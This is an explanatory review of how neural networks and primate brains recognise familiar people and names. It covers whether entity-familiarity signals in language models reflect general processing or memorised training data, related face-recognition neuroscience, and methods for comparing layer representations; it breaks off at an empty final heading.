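# Distinguishing perceptual from memorised recognition of familiar entities in neural networks

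## Familiar entities and the parts of a network that handle them

Neural networks trained on large collections of text or images respond differently to a famous person, city or film than to an obscure one. In this field, an *entity* is a particular person, place, work or organisation that one can name or picture. A *familiar entity* appeared often in the network's training data, while a *rare entity* seldom appeared. A *fabricated entity* is one that a researcher invented for a test, so it never appeared in the data. Researchers compare a network's behaviour and internal state across these groups to learn how it stores knowledge and why it sometimes produces confident falsehoods.

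In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, Google's family of openly available language models, questions such as when the famous basketball player LeBron James was born and when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born. They recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) at the end of each name, before the model began its answer. The activations already differed, in components that respond almost only to known names or almost only to unknown ones. Gemma 2 declined to answer about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers artificially strengthened a component that is normally active for known names.

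The difference may come from the way the network processes any name. "LeBron" is an unusual string, while "Wilson" and "Brown" are both common words, and a network that had never encountered the basketball player in training could still detect that. Alternatively, training may have stored something about LeBron James in particular, which the name activates. Both accounts fit the observation, so the difference alone does not decide between them. How early in the network the difference appears does not settle the question either, because a general computation could run late and a stored association could act early.

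### Familiarity, identification and recall

The word "recognition" covers several things, and a network can do some of them without the others. A *familiarity signal* is anything in a network's activations that distinguishes familiar entities from rare or made-up ones, without determining which entity is present. *Identification* determines which entity the input shows or names. *Factual recall* retrieves stored attributes of an identified entity, such as a birthplace. All three normally occur together for a famous entity like LeBron James, so the distinctions are easy to miss.

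Finding a face familiar and knowing whose it is are easier to tell apart in people. The psychologist George Mandler described a passenger who sees a man on a bus and is certain he has seen him before, but only after some thought realises that he is the butcher from the supermarket. *Clinical recognition memory testing in older adults should move beyond accuracy alone* uses the story to explain why "yes, I recognise him" tells a clinician little. In *Elements of person knowledge*, MacKenzie and Donaldson (2016) showed 24 people 400 famous faces and asked them to sort each as identified, familiar or unknown. After the researchers discarded noisy recordings, the average participant contributed 91 identified faces, 76 familiar ones and 128 unknown ones, so in about a quarter of the usable trials the participant knew the face but could not place it. Scalp electrodes recorded a difference between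 identified and merely familiar faces from about half a second after the picture appeared. An earlier experiment in the same study also suggested a faster signal for familiarity alone, but that effect was small and did not reach significance at the electrode where it was largest.

Identification without recall occurs when, for example, a reader has seen an author's name on a book spine for years and would not confuse her with a similarly named author, but cannot say anything about her. This is hard to test in people because they usually show that they have identified somebody by producing a fact. MacKenzie and Donaldson's participants, for instance, had to give a name, a role or a film. With a network, researchers can examine the activations instead. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examines whether mentions of the same entity cluster together inside five language models,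 even when the wording varies, and whether mentions of different entities stay apart, even when they share a name. The test does not require the models to state any facts about the entities. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures analogous to precision and recall.

Neuropsychologists have long tested the steps of recognising a person separately in patients. *Differential aspects of familiar people recognition disorders in right and left variants* (Gainotti, 2026) reviews studies of patients with temporal lobe damage, many of whom had semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of words, objects and people. The studies tested whether patients could tell faces or voices apart, judge whether one was familiar, give facts about the person and name them. Most could still tell faces and voices apart. Damage on the right mainly impaired the sense that a face or voice was familiar,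 while damage on the left mainly impaired naming. Three patients with right-sided disease did not fit this pattern, because they lost both the sense of familiarity and the biographical facts.

*Selective defects of face familiarity associated to a left temporo-occipital lesion* describes one patient who could match photographs of strangers without difficulty but did very badly on a test of 40 famous and 20 unknown faces. In that test, the patient has to say, in order, whether the face is familiar, what field the person belongs to, what fact singles the person out, and what the person's name is. Artificial networks may not be divided in the same way as brains, but the procedure still works well for them because it helps researchers avoid mistaking a failure at one step for a failure at another.

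A language model can find a name familiar, and even identify the person, yet fail to recall facts about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish family of language models, on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated athletes. In all four models, simple statistics on the activations before the answer began separated famous from fabricated names almost perfectly. However, from smallest to largest, the models gave fully correct answers for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes under strict grading, and 6, 16, 24 and 33 under a more lenient rubric. Small models typically identified the person correctly but then invented honours, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The sample is small, and the strict figures somewhat understate the models' recall because a length limit cut some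 answers short, but the gap between familiarity and recall is too wide for these limitations to explain.

A model can also answer correctly about an entity it doesn't know. For example, it may correctly guess an unfamiliar basketball player's country of birth because so many players come from the United States. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They acknowledge that lucky guesses can put some entities in the wrong group.

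### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most of these networks are *transformers*, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Names are often split into several tokens. The athletes' names in Brzezinka's test ran from 2 to 8 tokens in the smaller models and from 4 to 11 in the larger ones, which split text differently. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. The smallest Bielik model has 32 layers and 1,536 numbers per vector, and the largest has 50 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

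Each token position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. In simplified form, the vector at position *i* after layer *l* is

$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* is the output of attention and *m* is the output of the MLP. *Attention* moves information between positions. It consists of many heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much weight to give to the current and earlier positions and then brings in a weighted mixture of what they hold. The *MLP* (short for multilayer perceptron) is a feed-forward network that works on each position separately, so it can transform what has arrived at "James" but cannot fetch anything from "LeBron".

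Attention in language models of this kind only reaches backwards. The vector at "Le", if the tokenizer splits the name there, cannot reflect the rest of the name, and the vector at "James" cannot reflect the word "born" that follows it. Researchers therefore often read a network's activations at the last token of a name, the first position where the vector can reflect the whole name. Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention heads in Gemma 2 merge the name into that last token, while later heads extract attributes such as a birthplace and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

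Activations last only while the network is working on one input, so whatever training has stored must be in the *weights*, the fixed numbers that determine what attention and the MLPs compute. General processing depends on trained weights just as stored facts do, which makes the question about LeBron James harder than it first looks. The answer depends on whether the relevant weights are used for names in general or for his name in particular.

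*Depth* is a layer's position between input and output, expressed either as a layer number or as a fraction of the total number of layers. The choice matters when models have different numbers of layers. For example, layer 16 is halfway through the smallest Bielik model but only about a quarter of the way through the 60-layer one.

A *vision-language model* places a second network, the *vision encoder*, before the language model. The vision encoder, often a transformer itself, divides a picture into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. A connecting module converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the tokens of the question. The word "early" is therefore ambiguous, because the first layer of the language model comes after all the layers of the vision encoder. Most of the visual processing of a face may be finished before the language model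 receives any input.

### The long tail

Written text mentions a few entities very often and most entities rarely. The rarely mentioned ones are called the *long tail*. An entity's *exposure* is how often and how variedly it appeared in the training data. Outsiders can seldom count this directly, so many studies use popularity measures such as page views instead.

For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran software that matches names in text to database entries over 2.1 terabytes of training data. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, for example Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The rare questions were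 not simply harder, since human annotators who had the background text did best on them. The count is rough, because only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, but the trend is clear across a corpus of that size.

Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents that mention the subject alone no longer tracked accuracy. A person can appear often in the training data even when a particular fact about them is almost absent. A familiarity signal should therefore follow exposure to the person, while recall should follow exposure to the fact. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tests the expectation about familiarity by checking whether the signal rises steadily with the logarithm of an entity's popularity, with fabricated names as the reference point.

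### What depends on the answer

The most immediate use is predicting when a model will make something up. Brzezinka sampled 2,520 answers about the famous, obscure and fabricated athletes. Two were refusals, one was hedged, and the rest were stated as fact, even though the activations cleanly separated real stars from invented ones. A detector built on that signal could catch most questions about people who do not exist. It would be much less useful for catching Lewandowski's imaginary title, because his name is very familiar and no measure in the study reliably distinguished true from false answers about famous athletes.

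With images, the worry is that a model answers from memory while the picture contradicts it. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, edited pictures of common subjects so that a rabbit, say, had four ears, and asked 16 vision-language models to count. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of the models' errors the answer was the usual number. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" changed almost nothing, so the picture itself must have prompted the habitual answer. The models had used the image, then, but only far enough to recognise what kind of thing it showed. (Most of the subjects are kinds of thing, like rabbits, though some, such as the Starbucks logo, are closer to entities in the present sense.)

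Models can sometimes answer questions about an image without seeing it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. A good score on a visual benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model recognised anything in the image.

Someone may want a private person's details deleted from a trained network, and must then be able to check that they are gone. The most direct way to delete them is to retrain the network without the relevant text. Kandpal and colleagues removed every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training corpus, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had previously had many supporting documents.

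Few developers can afford to retrain a model each time they need to delete a fact, so in practice they would have to alter the finished network and test the result. If the altered model doesn't state the fact, that is only weak evidence that the fact is gone. Ferrando and colleagues got Gemma 2 to decline a question about a well-known basketball player just by strengthening a component that is active for unknown names. They did not change the weights, so whatever the model had stored about him was still there. *Before the Word* (2026), which studies how small models retrieve a name from a description, cites several findings that also indicate that a network can contain the information an answer needs and never produce it. A test of deletion therefore has to look for the fact in the activations as well as ask the model for it.

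## What makes recognition perceptual or memorised

Recognition is *perceptual* if it rests on computations that the network applies to any input of that kind, whether or not the entity appeared in training. It is *memorised* if it depends on what training stored about that particular entity. A thought experiment makes the boundary exact. Train one network on a dataset *D* and an identical one on the same data minus everything about an entity *e*, then give both the same task about *e*. If *R* is the score on that task, the memorised part of the first network's performance is

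$$M(e) = R_e(D) - R_e(D \setminus e)$$

averaged over several training runs, because runs differ by chance. Whatever the second network can still do, beyond guessing, is perceptual. Suppose the task is to judge whether two photographs show the same film star, and the networks score 95% and 85% where guessing would give 50%. Most of the ability is then perceptual, and ten points come from memory. If the task were to name the star, the second network could only guess. The split is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the task as well as on the network.

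Judging whether someone is familiar is an unusual task because the right answer is a fact about the training data. A network with no trace of LeBron James cannot detect that he was in the data. At best it can pick up cues that tend to go with fame, such as an unusual first name. If retraining the network without him in the data left its familiarity signal for him just as strong, the signal would be a response to such a cue.

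A perceptual skill can be learned. In *Computational insights into human perceptual expertise for familiar and unfamiliar face recognition*, Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2020) compared three copies of an image network: one with random weights, one trained to classify photographs of 584 kinds of object, and one trained to identify people from a similar number of photographs of faces. They then tested whether each copy could tell if two photographs of people it had never seen showed the same person. Only training on faces helped substantially, and it helped more when the network had learned more people. The skill is perceptual by the definition above because it works on strangers, even though the network learned it from other people's faces.

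The researchers then made the strangers familiar by training the networks on some photographs of each person, and repeated the test on the same held-out pictures. Performance rose sharply, though it came close to the ceiling only in networks with extensive training on faces. In those networks, the sharp gain appeared only at the output layer, which has one unit for each known person. The networks could improve by learning which person each description of a face belonged to, without changing the descriptions themselves.

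### Four combinations of kind and depth

The phrase "early perception, late memory" describes Blauch and colleagues' network fairly well, but it combines two separate distinctions. Processing can be general or specific to an entity, and either kind can happen early or late in a network.

Some early processing is general and treats familiar and unfamiliar entities alike. The first layers of an image network like the one above slide small filters across the whole picture. A filter that detects vertical edges will respond to those in a star's jaw, a stranger's jaw or a door frame. Similarly, an early component of a language model that detects letter patterns, such as two capitalised words in a row, would respond as readily to Wilson Brown, the invented basketball player, as to LeBron James.

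Early processing can also be specific to one entity. Suppose, for simplicity, that "LeBron" and "James" are one token each. An attention head in the first layer can copy information about the preceding token to the position of "James", where a unit in the same layer's MLP computes

$$h = \max(0,\; p + q - 1.5)$$

Here *p* is 1 if the preceding token is "LeBron", *q* is 1 if the current token is "James", and each is 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 0.5 for LeBron James and 0 for LeBron Smith, Jesse James and every other name. A single layer can implement this unit, but training would be unlikely to produce it unless the pair occurred in the data. The transformer architecture also allows an early layer to store an idiom or a fact in the same way.

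General processing can happen late in a network. For example, a user might mention Wilson Brown in the first sentence of a prompt and Wilson Browne in the last, then ask whether they are the same person. The network needs several layers to assemble each name from its tokens before it can compare them. The comparison therefore happens late, but it should work even for names that nobody has ever used. Blauch and colleagues' network is a real example, since the layers just below its output still represent strangers' faces well.

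In Gemma 2, attention heads in later layers extract attributes such as a person's birthplace. Each of these heads may work for thousands of names, so the mechanism can be general. But the answer "Akron" depends on what the model stored about LeBron James in particular during training, so the recall is memorised.

### Why an early signal need not be perceptual

Suppose a researcher finds that the activations at layer 3 of a 32-layer language model already separate famous names from invented ones. To conclude from this that the model recognises famous names perceptually, the researcher needs three premises: that the signal really is present at layer 3, that early layers do only general processing, and that the model's later recognition depends on this signal.

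The first premise is an ordinary measurement, and the researcher may well be right about it, but the claim about early layers is less certain. Training adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce the same error, and nothing restricts the early layers to general skills. The unit for "LeBron James" above shows that one layer can hold an association with a single name. A language model also looks up each token's vector in a table before layer 1 computes anything. If a famous surname is a single token, the texts that mention its bearer will have shaped that vector, so it may already contain information about the person.

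The belief that early layers are general comes partly from image networks, where many early filters respond to edges and patches of colour. Researchers learned this by examining the filters. They would have to examine the signal at layer 3 in the same way, because they cannot tell from its depth what produced it.

The third premise can be false even if the signal is general. The model might detect at layer 3 that "LeBron" is an unusual string but not use that information, and instead identify him through an association stored at layer 10. The researcher would then have described the signal correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model recognises the name.

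### Why a late signal need not be memorised

The opposite argument is that a signal first appearing at a late layer, such as layer 20, must come from memory because the model has finished processing the input by then.

One weakness is that a network may carry the information before this method detects it, in a form that the researcher's classifier cannot read. Classifiers can also miss information in human brain activity. *No semantic information is necessary to evoke general neural signatures of face familiarity* (Dalski, Kovács and Ambrus, 2022) reported a familiarity signal for faces that participants had learned in a brief sorting task. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, using classifiers trained and tested within each participant, had found no robust signal. The later analysis used recordings from a different phase and classifiers trained on other people's data. Dalski and colleagues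 point out that a classifier performing at chance does not show that the brain treats two groups of faces alike.

General processing is probably not over by layer 20 either. The model can compare Wilson Brown with Wilson Browne only after it has processed both names, and it must still choose a grammatical next word whoever the sentence is about. A late signal may also be a consequence of recognition. For example, a model that is about to decline a question may prepare the refusal in its later layers, using the same mechanism for every unknown name. A researcher who compares famous with invented names in those layers would find a strong difference, but part of it would come from the refusal.

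### Four tests of the kind of processing

Experiments that change the entity, the network's exposure to it or the network itself can show what kind of processing the network uses, but depth cannot. The most direct experiment is *transfer*, which tests whether the network can still do the task with entities it never saw in training, as Blauch and colleagues did with strangers' faces.

Researchers often train a classifier on a network's activations for some famous and invented names and show that it also works on other famous names. This shows that the signal takes a similar form across entities, but not that it is perceptual, because the other famous names were in the network's training data too.

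Failure to transfer is also hard to interpret, because the network may simply be weak. Kramer, Young and Burton built a largely linear model of face recognition that separated familiar people well but did badly on strangers. They took this to mean that most of the variation between pictures of one person is specific to that person and has to be learned separately for each. Blauch and colleagues replied that this model underestimated how well people do with strangers, and their deep network transferred much better. Young and Burton responded in *Insights from computational models of face recognition*, agreeing on several points but still stressing the role of variation within each person. The two groups disagree about how much a learner can carry over to a new face, which depends partly on the learner tested.

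Another test is *dependence on exposure*. More training on one particular entity should improve how well the network recognises it if recognition is memorised, but should make little difference if recognition is perceptual. The comparison is cleanest when only the exposure changes, as when Blauch and colleagues tested the same photographs before and after familiarisation. Comparing famous with obscure people is a weaker test, because they differ in more than exposure.

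*Progressive neuronal plasticity in primate visual cortex during stimulus familiarization* (Koyano et al., 2023) found that face-selective neurons in macaques adapted to repeated pictures at different rates, with time constants from 2 to 30 days. The paper suggests that the brain's familiarity signal strengthens as the slower neurons also adapt. If artificial networks behave similarly, a test with only two levels of exposure could miss an effect that appears only with more exposure.

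The third test is *sensitivity to small changes that alter identity*. Changing "LeBron James" to "LeBron Jones" replaces only two letters, but the name no longer refers to the basketball player. "James, LeBron" rearranges the whole string but still refers to him. A signal tied to the entity should drop in the first case and persist in the second, whereas a signal tied to the surface of the input should drop more in the second, where more of the text changes.

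Recognising people requires both telling different people apart and seeing that different pictures show the same person. Blauch and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants sorted photographs of two people into one pile per person. Participants who knew the two people made two piles, while those who did not made seven on average. Those who did not know them seldom put different people in the same pile, but they failed to see that very different pictures showed the same person. A test that only checked whether they could tell two people apart would have missed this. *Reply to Rossion* (2018) notes that people can remember particular photographs of a stranger very well and still generalise poorly to new ones. A test should therefore always include pictures that the network has not seen.

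*Selective removal* means taking away what training stored about one entity, or disabling one part of the network, and checking what else gets worse. If the network fails to recognise only that entity, the removed material was specific to it. If recognition of unfamiliar entities gets equally worse, the network used the material for recognition in general. Retraining without an entity's documents most closely matches the definition of memorised recognition. Disabling a component is a substitute that takes less compute, but it can mislead if the network stores the same association in two places, since recognition then survives the loss of one copy and looks perceptual.

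### Hard cases

These tests are most useful in unclear cases. For example, a model may still answer correctly when asked about "LeBron Jmaes". The unit that detects the exact pair "LeBron" and "James" would not activate, so the model must have corrected the name or identified him in another way. To test for correction, one could introduce an invented person in the prompt, misspell her name in the question and check whether the model connects the two. If it does, it has a general ability to handle misspellings. The facts about the basketball player are still memorised, so a correct answer about "LeBron Jmaes" combines perceptual and memorised processing. Common misspellings occur in the training data, and the model may have memorised them as alternative names, so the test should use a misspelling that is unlikely to have appeared there.

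An invented name such as "Serena Jordan" combines parts of famous names but is supposed to name nobody. If the familiarity signal is high, the network may simply be adding up the familiarity of the parts. That signal would depend on exposure to other people with those names, so it would not be memorised recognition of Serena Jordan. A test is to compare real and invented names whose parts are equally common. If the signal depends only on the parts, it should be similar for both.

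If a network gives a film star's name to a photograph of an unknown man who looks very like the star, it has applied a memorised association to the wrong person. Its general description of faces places the two men close together, and a stored link between that description and the star supplies the name. If the network were retrained without the star, it should stop giving the name but still place the two faces close together. Training it on the lookalike as a separate person should help it tell the two men apart. In a network like Blauch and colleagues', that improvement might appear only at the output.

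A name can also be familiar to someone who knows no facts about the person, like a photographer's name that appears under thousands of pictures. Dalski and colleagues created a similar familiarity with faces. Participants spent a little over five minutes on average sorting photographs of two unknown women into two groups, and learned neither their names nor their occupations. They then saw many more photographs of the two women, mixed with pictures of other women, and finally judged whether pairs of new photographs showed the same person.

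To look for a familiarity signal, the researchers trained classifiers on brain recordings from 23 other people, who had met a different set of strangers in person for about an hour on each of three days. The classifiers also detected familiarity in the first group when both photographs showed the same woman from the sorting task. The participants knew nothing about her life, so the signal cannot have come from recalling biographical facts. It still counts as memorised, because it depended on having learned that particular face. The analysis included only correctly answered trials, so it provides little evidence about faces the participants had learned badly.

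### Familiar faces in the macaque brain

In the most closely measured biological case, the same cells show both general and memorised processing. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from three small areas of the macaque temporal lobe that respond to faces: the anterior medial patch (AM), a patch in the perirhinal cortex (PR), which is important for visual memory, and a patch in the temporal pole (TP). The animals saw 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces mixed with 36 familiar ones. According to the paper's supplement, nine of the familiar faces belonged to current or former companions, eight came from pictures and 19 from films.

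The researchers described every face by a list of numbers, **f**, covering its shape and its appearance. For unfamiliar faces, a simple formula captured much of a cell's behaviour:

$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0$$

The cell's response *r* grows as a face moves along the direction **c**, which the researchers call its preferred axis. The last term is a constant. The same rule applies to any face, including one the animal has never seen, so it is a clear example of perceptual processing.

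They then asked whether a cell uses the same axis for faces that the animal knows. For each cell, they calculated one axis from 964 unfamiliar faces, another from the 36 familiar ones, and a third, as a control, from 36 unfamiliar faces left out of the first set. At first the familiar and unfamiliar axes agreed. Later in the response to the same picture, the familiar axis in AM and PR rotated away from the unfamiliar one, while the control axis stayed closer to it. A decoder trained on unfamiliar faces could therefore reconstruct familiar ones from the early activity but did poorly with the late activity.

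| | AM | PR | TP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells begin to respond to faces | 95 ms | 105 ms | 90 ms |
| Familiarity becomes decodable | 95 ms | 105 ms | 135 ms |
| Axis for familiar faces diverges | 105 ms | 155 or 175 ms | 255 ms, much weaker |

(The paper gives both figures for the rotation in PR, one in the text and one in a caption.)

Exposure to the familiar faces best explains the rotation of the axes in AM and PR. To check whether these faces simply looked different, She and colleagues selected 30 familiar and 30 unfamiliar faces with matching distributions of each main feature and of the distances between faces. The rotation remained. They had also generated all the monkey faces with the same computer model, so the two groups did not differ in whether they were artificially rendered. Lower contrast, which weakens responses overall, did not rotate the axes.

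The familiarity signal appeared before the rotation. In AM and PR, the researchers could decode whether a face was familiar as soon as the cells began to respond to faces. At that point, the cells still used the same axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces, but the responses to familiar faces had shifted together in another direction. Information about past exposure was therefore present from the start, alongside the general code, so even here memory did not simply follow perception. She and colleagues suspect that some of the early difference reflects how much a face stands out at that moment. They regard the later rotation as the more reliable sign of memory because it was stable across experiments.

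Average response strength did not reliably indicate whether a face was familiar, because it depended on the mix of pictures. In a first experiment, in which familiar pictures outnumbered unfamiliar ones by about two to one, all three areas responded more strongly to unfamiliar faces. When the 36 familiar faces were shown among 1,000 unfamiliar ones, all three areas responded more strongly to the familiar faces.

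She and colleagues also tested whether the memory effect in AM came from PR, which sends AM strong feedback. They silenced PR by injecting muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, and recorded 85 cells in AM before and after. Many of the cells changed their firing rates considerably, but the changes were similar for familiar and unfamiliar faces. The axes still rotated, and familiarity was as easy to decode as before. The effect in AM therefore persists without PR, although this does not show that AM produces it alone. The middle lateral patch, an earlier area that feeds AM, also showed a rotation, and familiarity was decodable there even sooner. The memory of a face is therefore unlikely to be stored in one late area.

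It is unclear whether human brains do the same. *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding of human face familiarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from electrodes in the brains of neurosurgical patients who viewed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. In the ventral temporal cortex, which handles visual features, activity followed preferred axes about equally well for familiar and unfamiliar faces, with average correlations of 0.40 and 0.38. Familiarity was more distinct in the medial temporal lobe, which is involved in memory. But the ventral temporal recordings pooled the activity of many neurons, so they could have missed a rotation in individual cells.

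### How early familiarity appears in people

Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, has given a much earlier estimate than usual of when the human brain distinguishes familiar faces from unfamiliar ones. In *Neural Correlates of Face Familiarity Perception*, Ehrenberg, Tsourides and colleagues (2022) showed 16 adults five photographs of each of 40 celebrities they knew and 40 foreign celebrities they did not. Using the MEG recordings, a classifier could distinguish the two groups starting about 85 ms after a picture appeared, and its accuracy peaked at over 75% at 145 ms. Standard computer descriptions of the images, such as their colours and local textures, did not separate the groups, so simple differences between the photographs are an unlikely explanation.

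The timing is less certain than it looks. Ehrenberg and colleagues say in one place that they chose the best classifier by its performance on the test data, and in another that they used the training data. Choosing on the test data would inflate the accuracy and could make a weak early signal look significant. Each measurement also covered a 50 ms window, so the signal's start time is approximate. The classifier failed to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar objects or names, which the researchers take as evidence that the signal is specific to faces. But it had much less to learn from in those tests, with 40 pictures in each group of objects and 20 in each group of names, compared with 200 in each group of faces.

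Other methods give later times. *A neural marker of the human face identity familiarity effect* reports an electrical response to face identity that emerged at about 180 ms and was 3.4 times larger for famous than for unfamiliar faces. *Shared neural codes of recognition memory*, which looks for signals common to different experiments, found a signal shared between familiarity with newly learned objects and familiarity with faces from about 200 ms. For objects that participants said they remembered, the shared signal began only at about 400 ms. These studies measure different things, so the later times do not refute the earlier ones.

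The 85 ms figure, if it holds up, is compatible with the macaque results. It concerns when familiarity becomes decodable, which also happened early in AM. The rotation is a change in how cells represent a known face, and Ehrenberg and colleagues did not test for such a change. The early signal would also not be perceptual in the sense used here. The participants' brain responses differed between people they knew and people they did not, and if the control for image differences is adequate, only past exposure can explain that difference.

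### The dispute over the temporal pole

She and colleagues found little sign of the memory-related rotation in TP. This conflicts with *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole* (Landi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2021), which described cells there that specialise in familiar faces. In two macaques, 98 TP cells responded on average more than three times as strongly to monkeys the animals knew personally as to monkeys they did not. The activity in TP also distinguished individual monkeys, but only familiar ones. In AM, by contrast, 130 cells showed no overall preference for familiar faces and distinguished individuals in every group.

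Landi and colleagues also blurred the pictures in ten steps. As a familiar face became clearer, the response in TP rose abruptly, as one would expect from a mechanism that either recognises a particular individual or does not. Unfamiliar faces did not produce this pattern in TP, and neither familiar nor unfamiliar faces produced it in AM. Yet the cells in TP responded about as quickly as those in AM. If this description of TP is right, its processing is both fast and specific to known individuals, a combination that "early perception, late memory" leaves out.

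She et al. object that Landi et al. never showed the animals truly unfamiliar faces. By the end of the study, the animals had seen every picture thousands of times, including those of monkeys they had never met. Landi et al. cite the same fact as a strength. They argue that because the animals had seen all the pictures so often, the difference must come from meeting some of the monkeys in real life. Landi et al. were therefore comparing personal acquaintance with familiarity from pictures, while She et al. were comparing known faces with new ones.

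In their first experiment, She and colleagues found that TP responded more strongly to unfamiliar faces than to personally familiar ones, and more strongly to the faces of other species than to those of humans or monkeys. The mix of pictures may partly explain why Landi and colleagues found stronger responses to familiar faces in TP. They showed 12 familiar monkeys and 72 unfamiliar ones, and in She and colleagues' second experiment rare familiar faces produced stronger responses. That would not easily explain why Landi and colleagues saw the preference in TP but not in AM. An experiment with equal numbers of personal acquaintances, faces known from pictures and new faces would be a better test.

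### From time in the brain to depth in a network

Cells in AM keep responding while signals from their neighbours and from other areas reach them, so the same cells can use one code at first and another later. A layer in a feed-forward network processes an input only once, so 95 ms and 200 ms don't correspond to an early layer and a late one. A language model runs each layer again for every new token, but each run processes a new position.

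Even within the brain, the timing of a response does not reliably indicate an area's position in the processing hierarchy. In She and colleagues' second experiment, cells in TP began to respond to faces slightly before those in AM and PR, although TP lies at the far end of the temporal lobe. The middle lateral patch feeds AM, but its average firing rates for familiar and unfamiliar faces did not separate lastingly until 160 ms, compared with 140 ms in AM. The researchers suggest that AM may send a familiarity signal back to the middle lateral patch.

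The experimental logic applies to transformers better than the timings do. Every layer in a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so researchers can test whether the network represents familiar entities differently in later layers. For example, they could train a classifier on rare names to detect whether the surname comes first, then apply it at each layer to familiar names and held-out rare names. If it worked equally well on both groups in early layers but later failed only on familiar names, the network's code for those names would have changed, much as AM's does. To show that exposure caused the change, researchers would still need names matched in length, spelling and word frequency, or networks trained with and without the familiar names.

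Disabling a component of a network can weaken a familiarity signal even if the component stores nothing about familiar entities, because the component may amplify activity for every input. Researchers therefore need to make the same measurement with unfamiliar names or faces.

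## Comparing representations between layers

A classifier tests a layer for one property at a time. Researchers also compare whole layers by collecting the activations at two layers for the same set of entities and computing a single score for how similar the two sets of activations are. Plotting these scores over depth may show where a network starts to handle famous names differently from obscure ones, depending on which differences the score measures.

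The simplest comparison, checking whether unit 17 responds to the same names in both layers, rarely works because a unit's role is largely arbitrary. Suppose a layer produces activations *X* and the next layer multiplies them by a weight matrix *W*. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *X* by *XA* and *W* by *A*⁻¹*W* leaves the network's output unchanged, although every unit in the first layer might now respond differently. Layers can also have different numbers of units.

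Every layer of a transformer adds to the same vector, the residual stream, so the 17th number in that vector keeps its position from one layer to the next. But a later layer can write the same information in a different direction, and positions do not correspond at all between separately trained networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attempt to match groups of neurons across networks, which found only very small matches in the intermediate layers.

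### Distances, correlations and dot products

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares distances between entities instead of individual units. Neuroscientists have used it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of entities in each of two layers, then correlates the two lists of distances. With 84 names, each list has 3,486 distances. The score is high if names that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other. With ordinary straight-line distances, rotating all the vectors in a layer together or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score.

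*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the entities. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the narrower layer has *p* units, there are *p* correlations ρ, and one common score averages their squares:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2$$

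Because CCA chooses the weights freely, the score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either layer, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The next layer could undo such a transformation, which is a reason to ignore it. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that no score with this property can distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are entities. With 4,096 adjustable weights and only 84 names, a weighted sum can reproduce almost any list of 84 numbers, so the correlations are perfect whatever the layer contains.

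Two variants are meant to make CCA more robust. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first discards the directions in which a layer's activations vary least, keeping enough directions to explain, say, 99% of the variance. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares dot products. Let *X* and *Y* hold the activations at two layers, with one row per entity and one column per unit, and subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

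$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the norm ‖·‖ with subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. It also equals the result of multiplying the two layers' tables of entity-by-entity dot products cell by cell and adding up, so CKA, like RSA, compares how the layers arrange the entities. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1.

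Some papers misprint the denominator with squared norms. A quick check is that any layer compared with itself must score 1.

### How fame can hide identity

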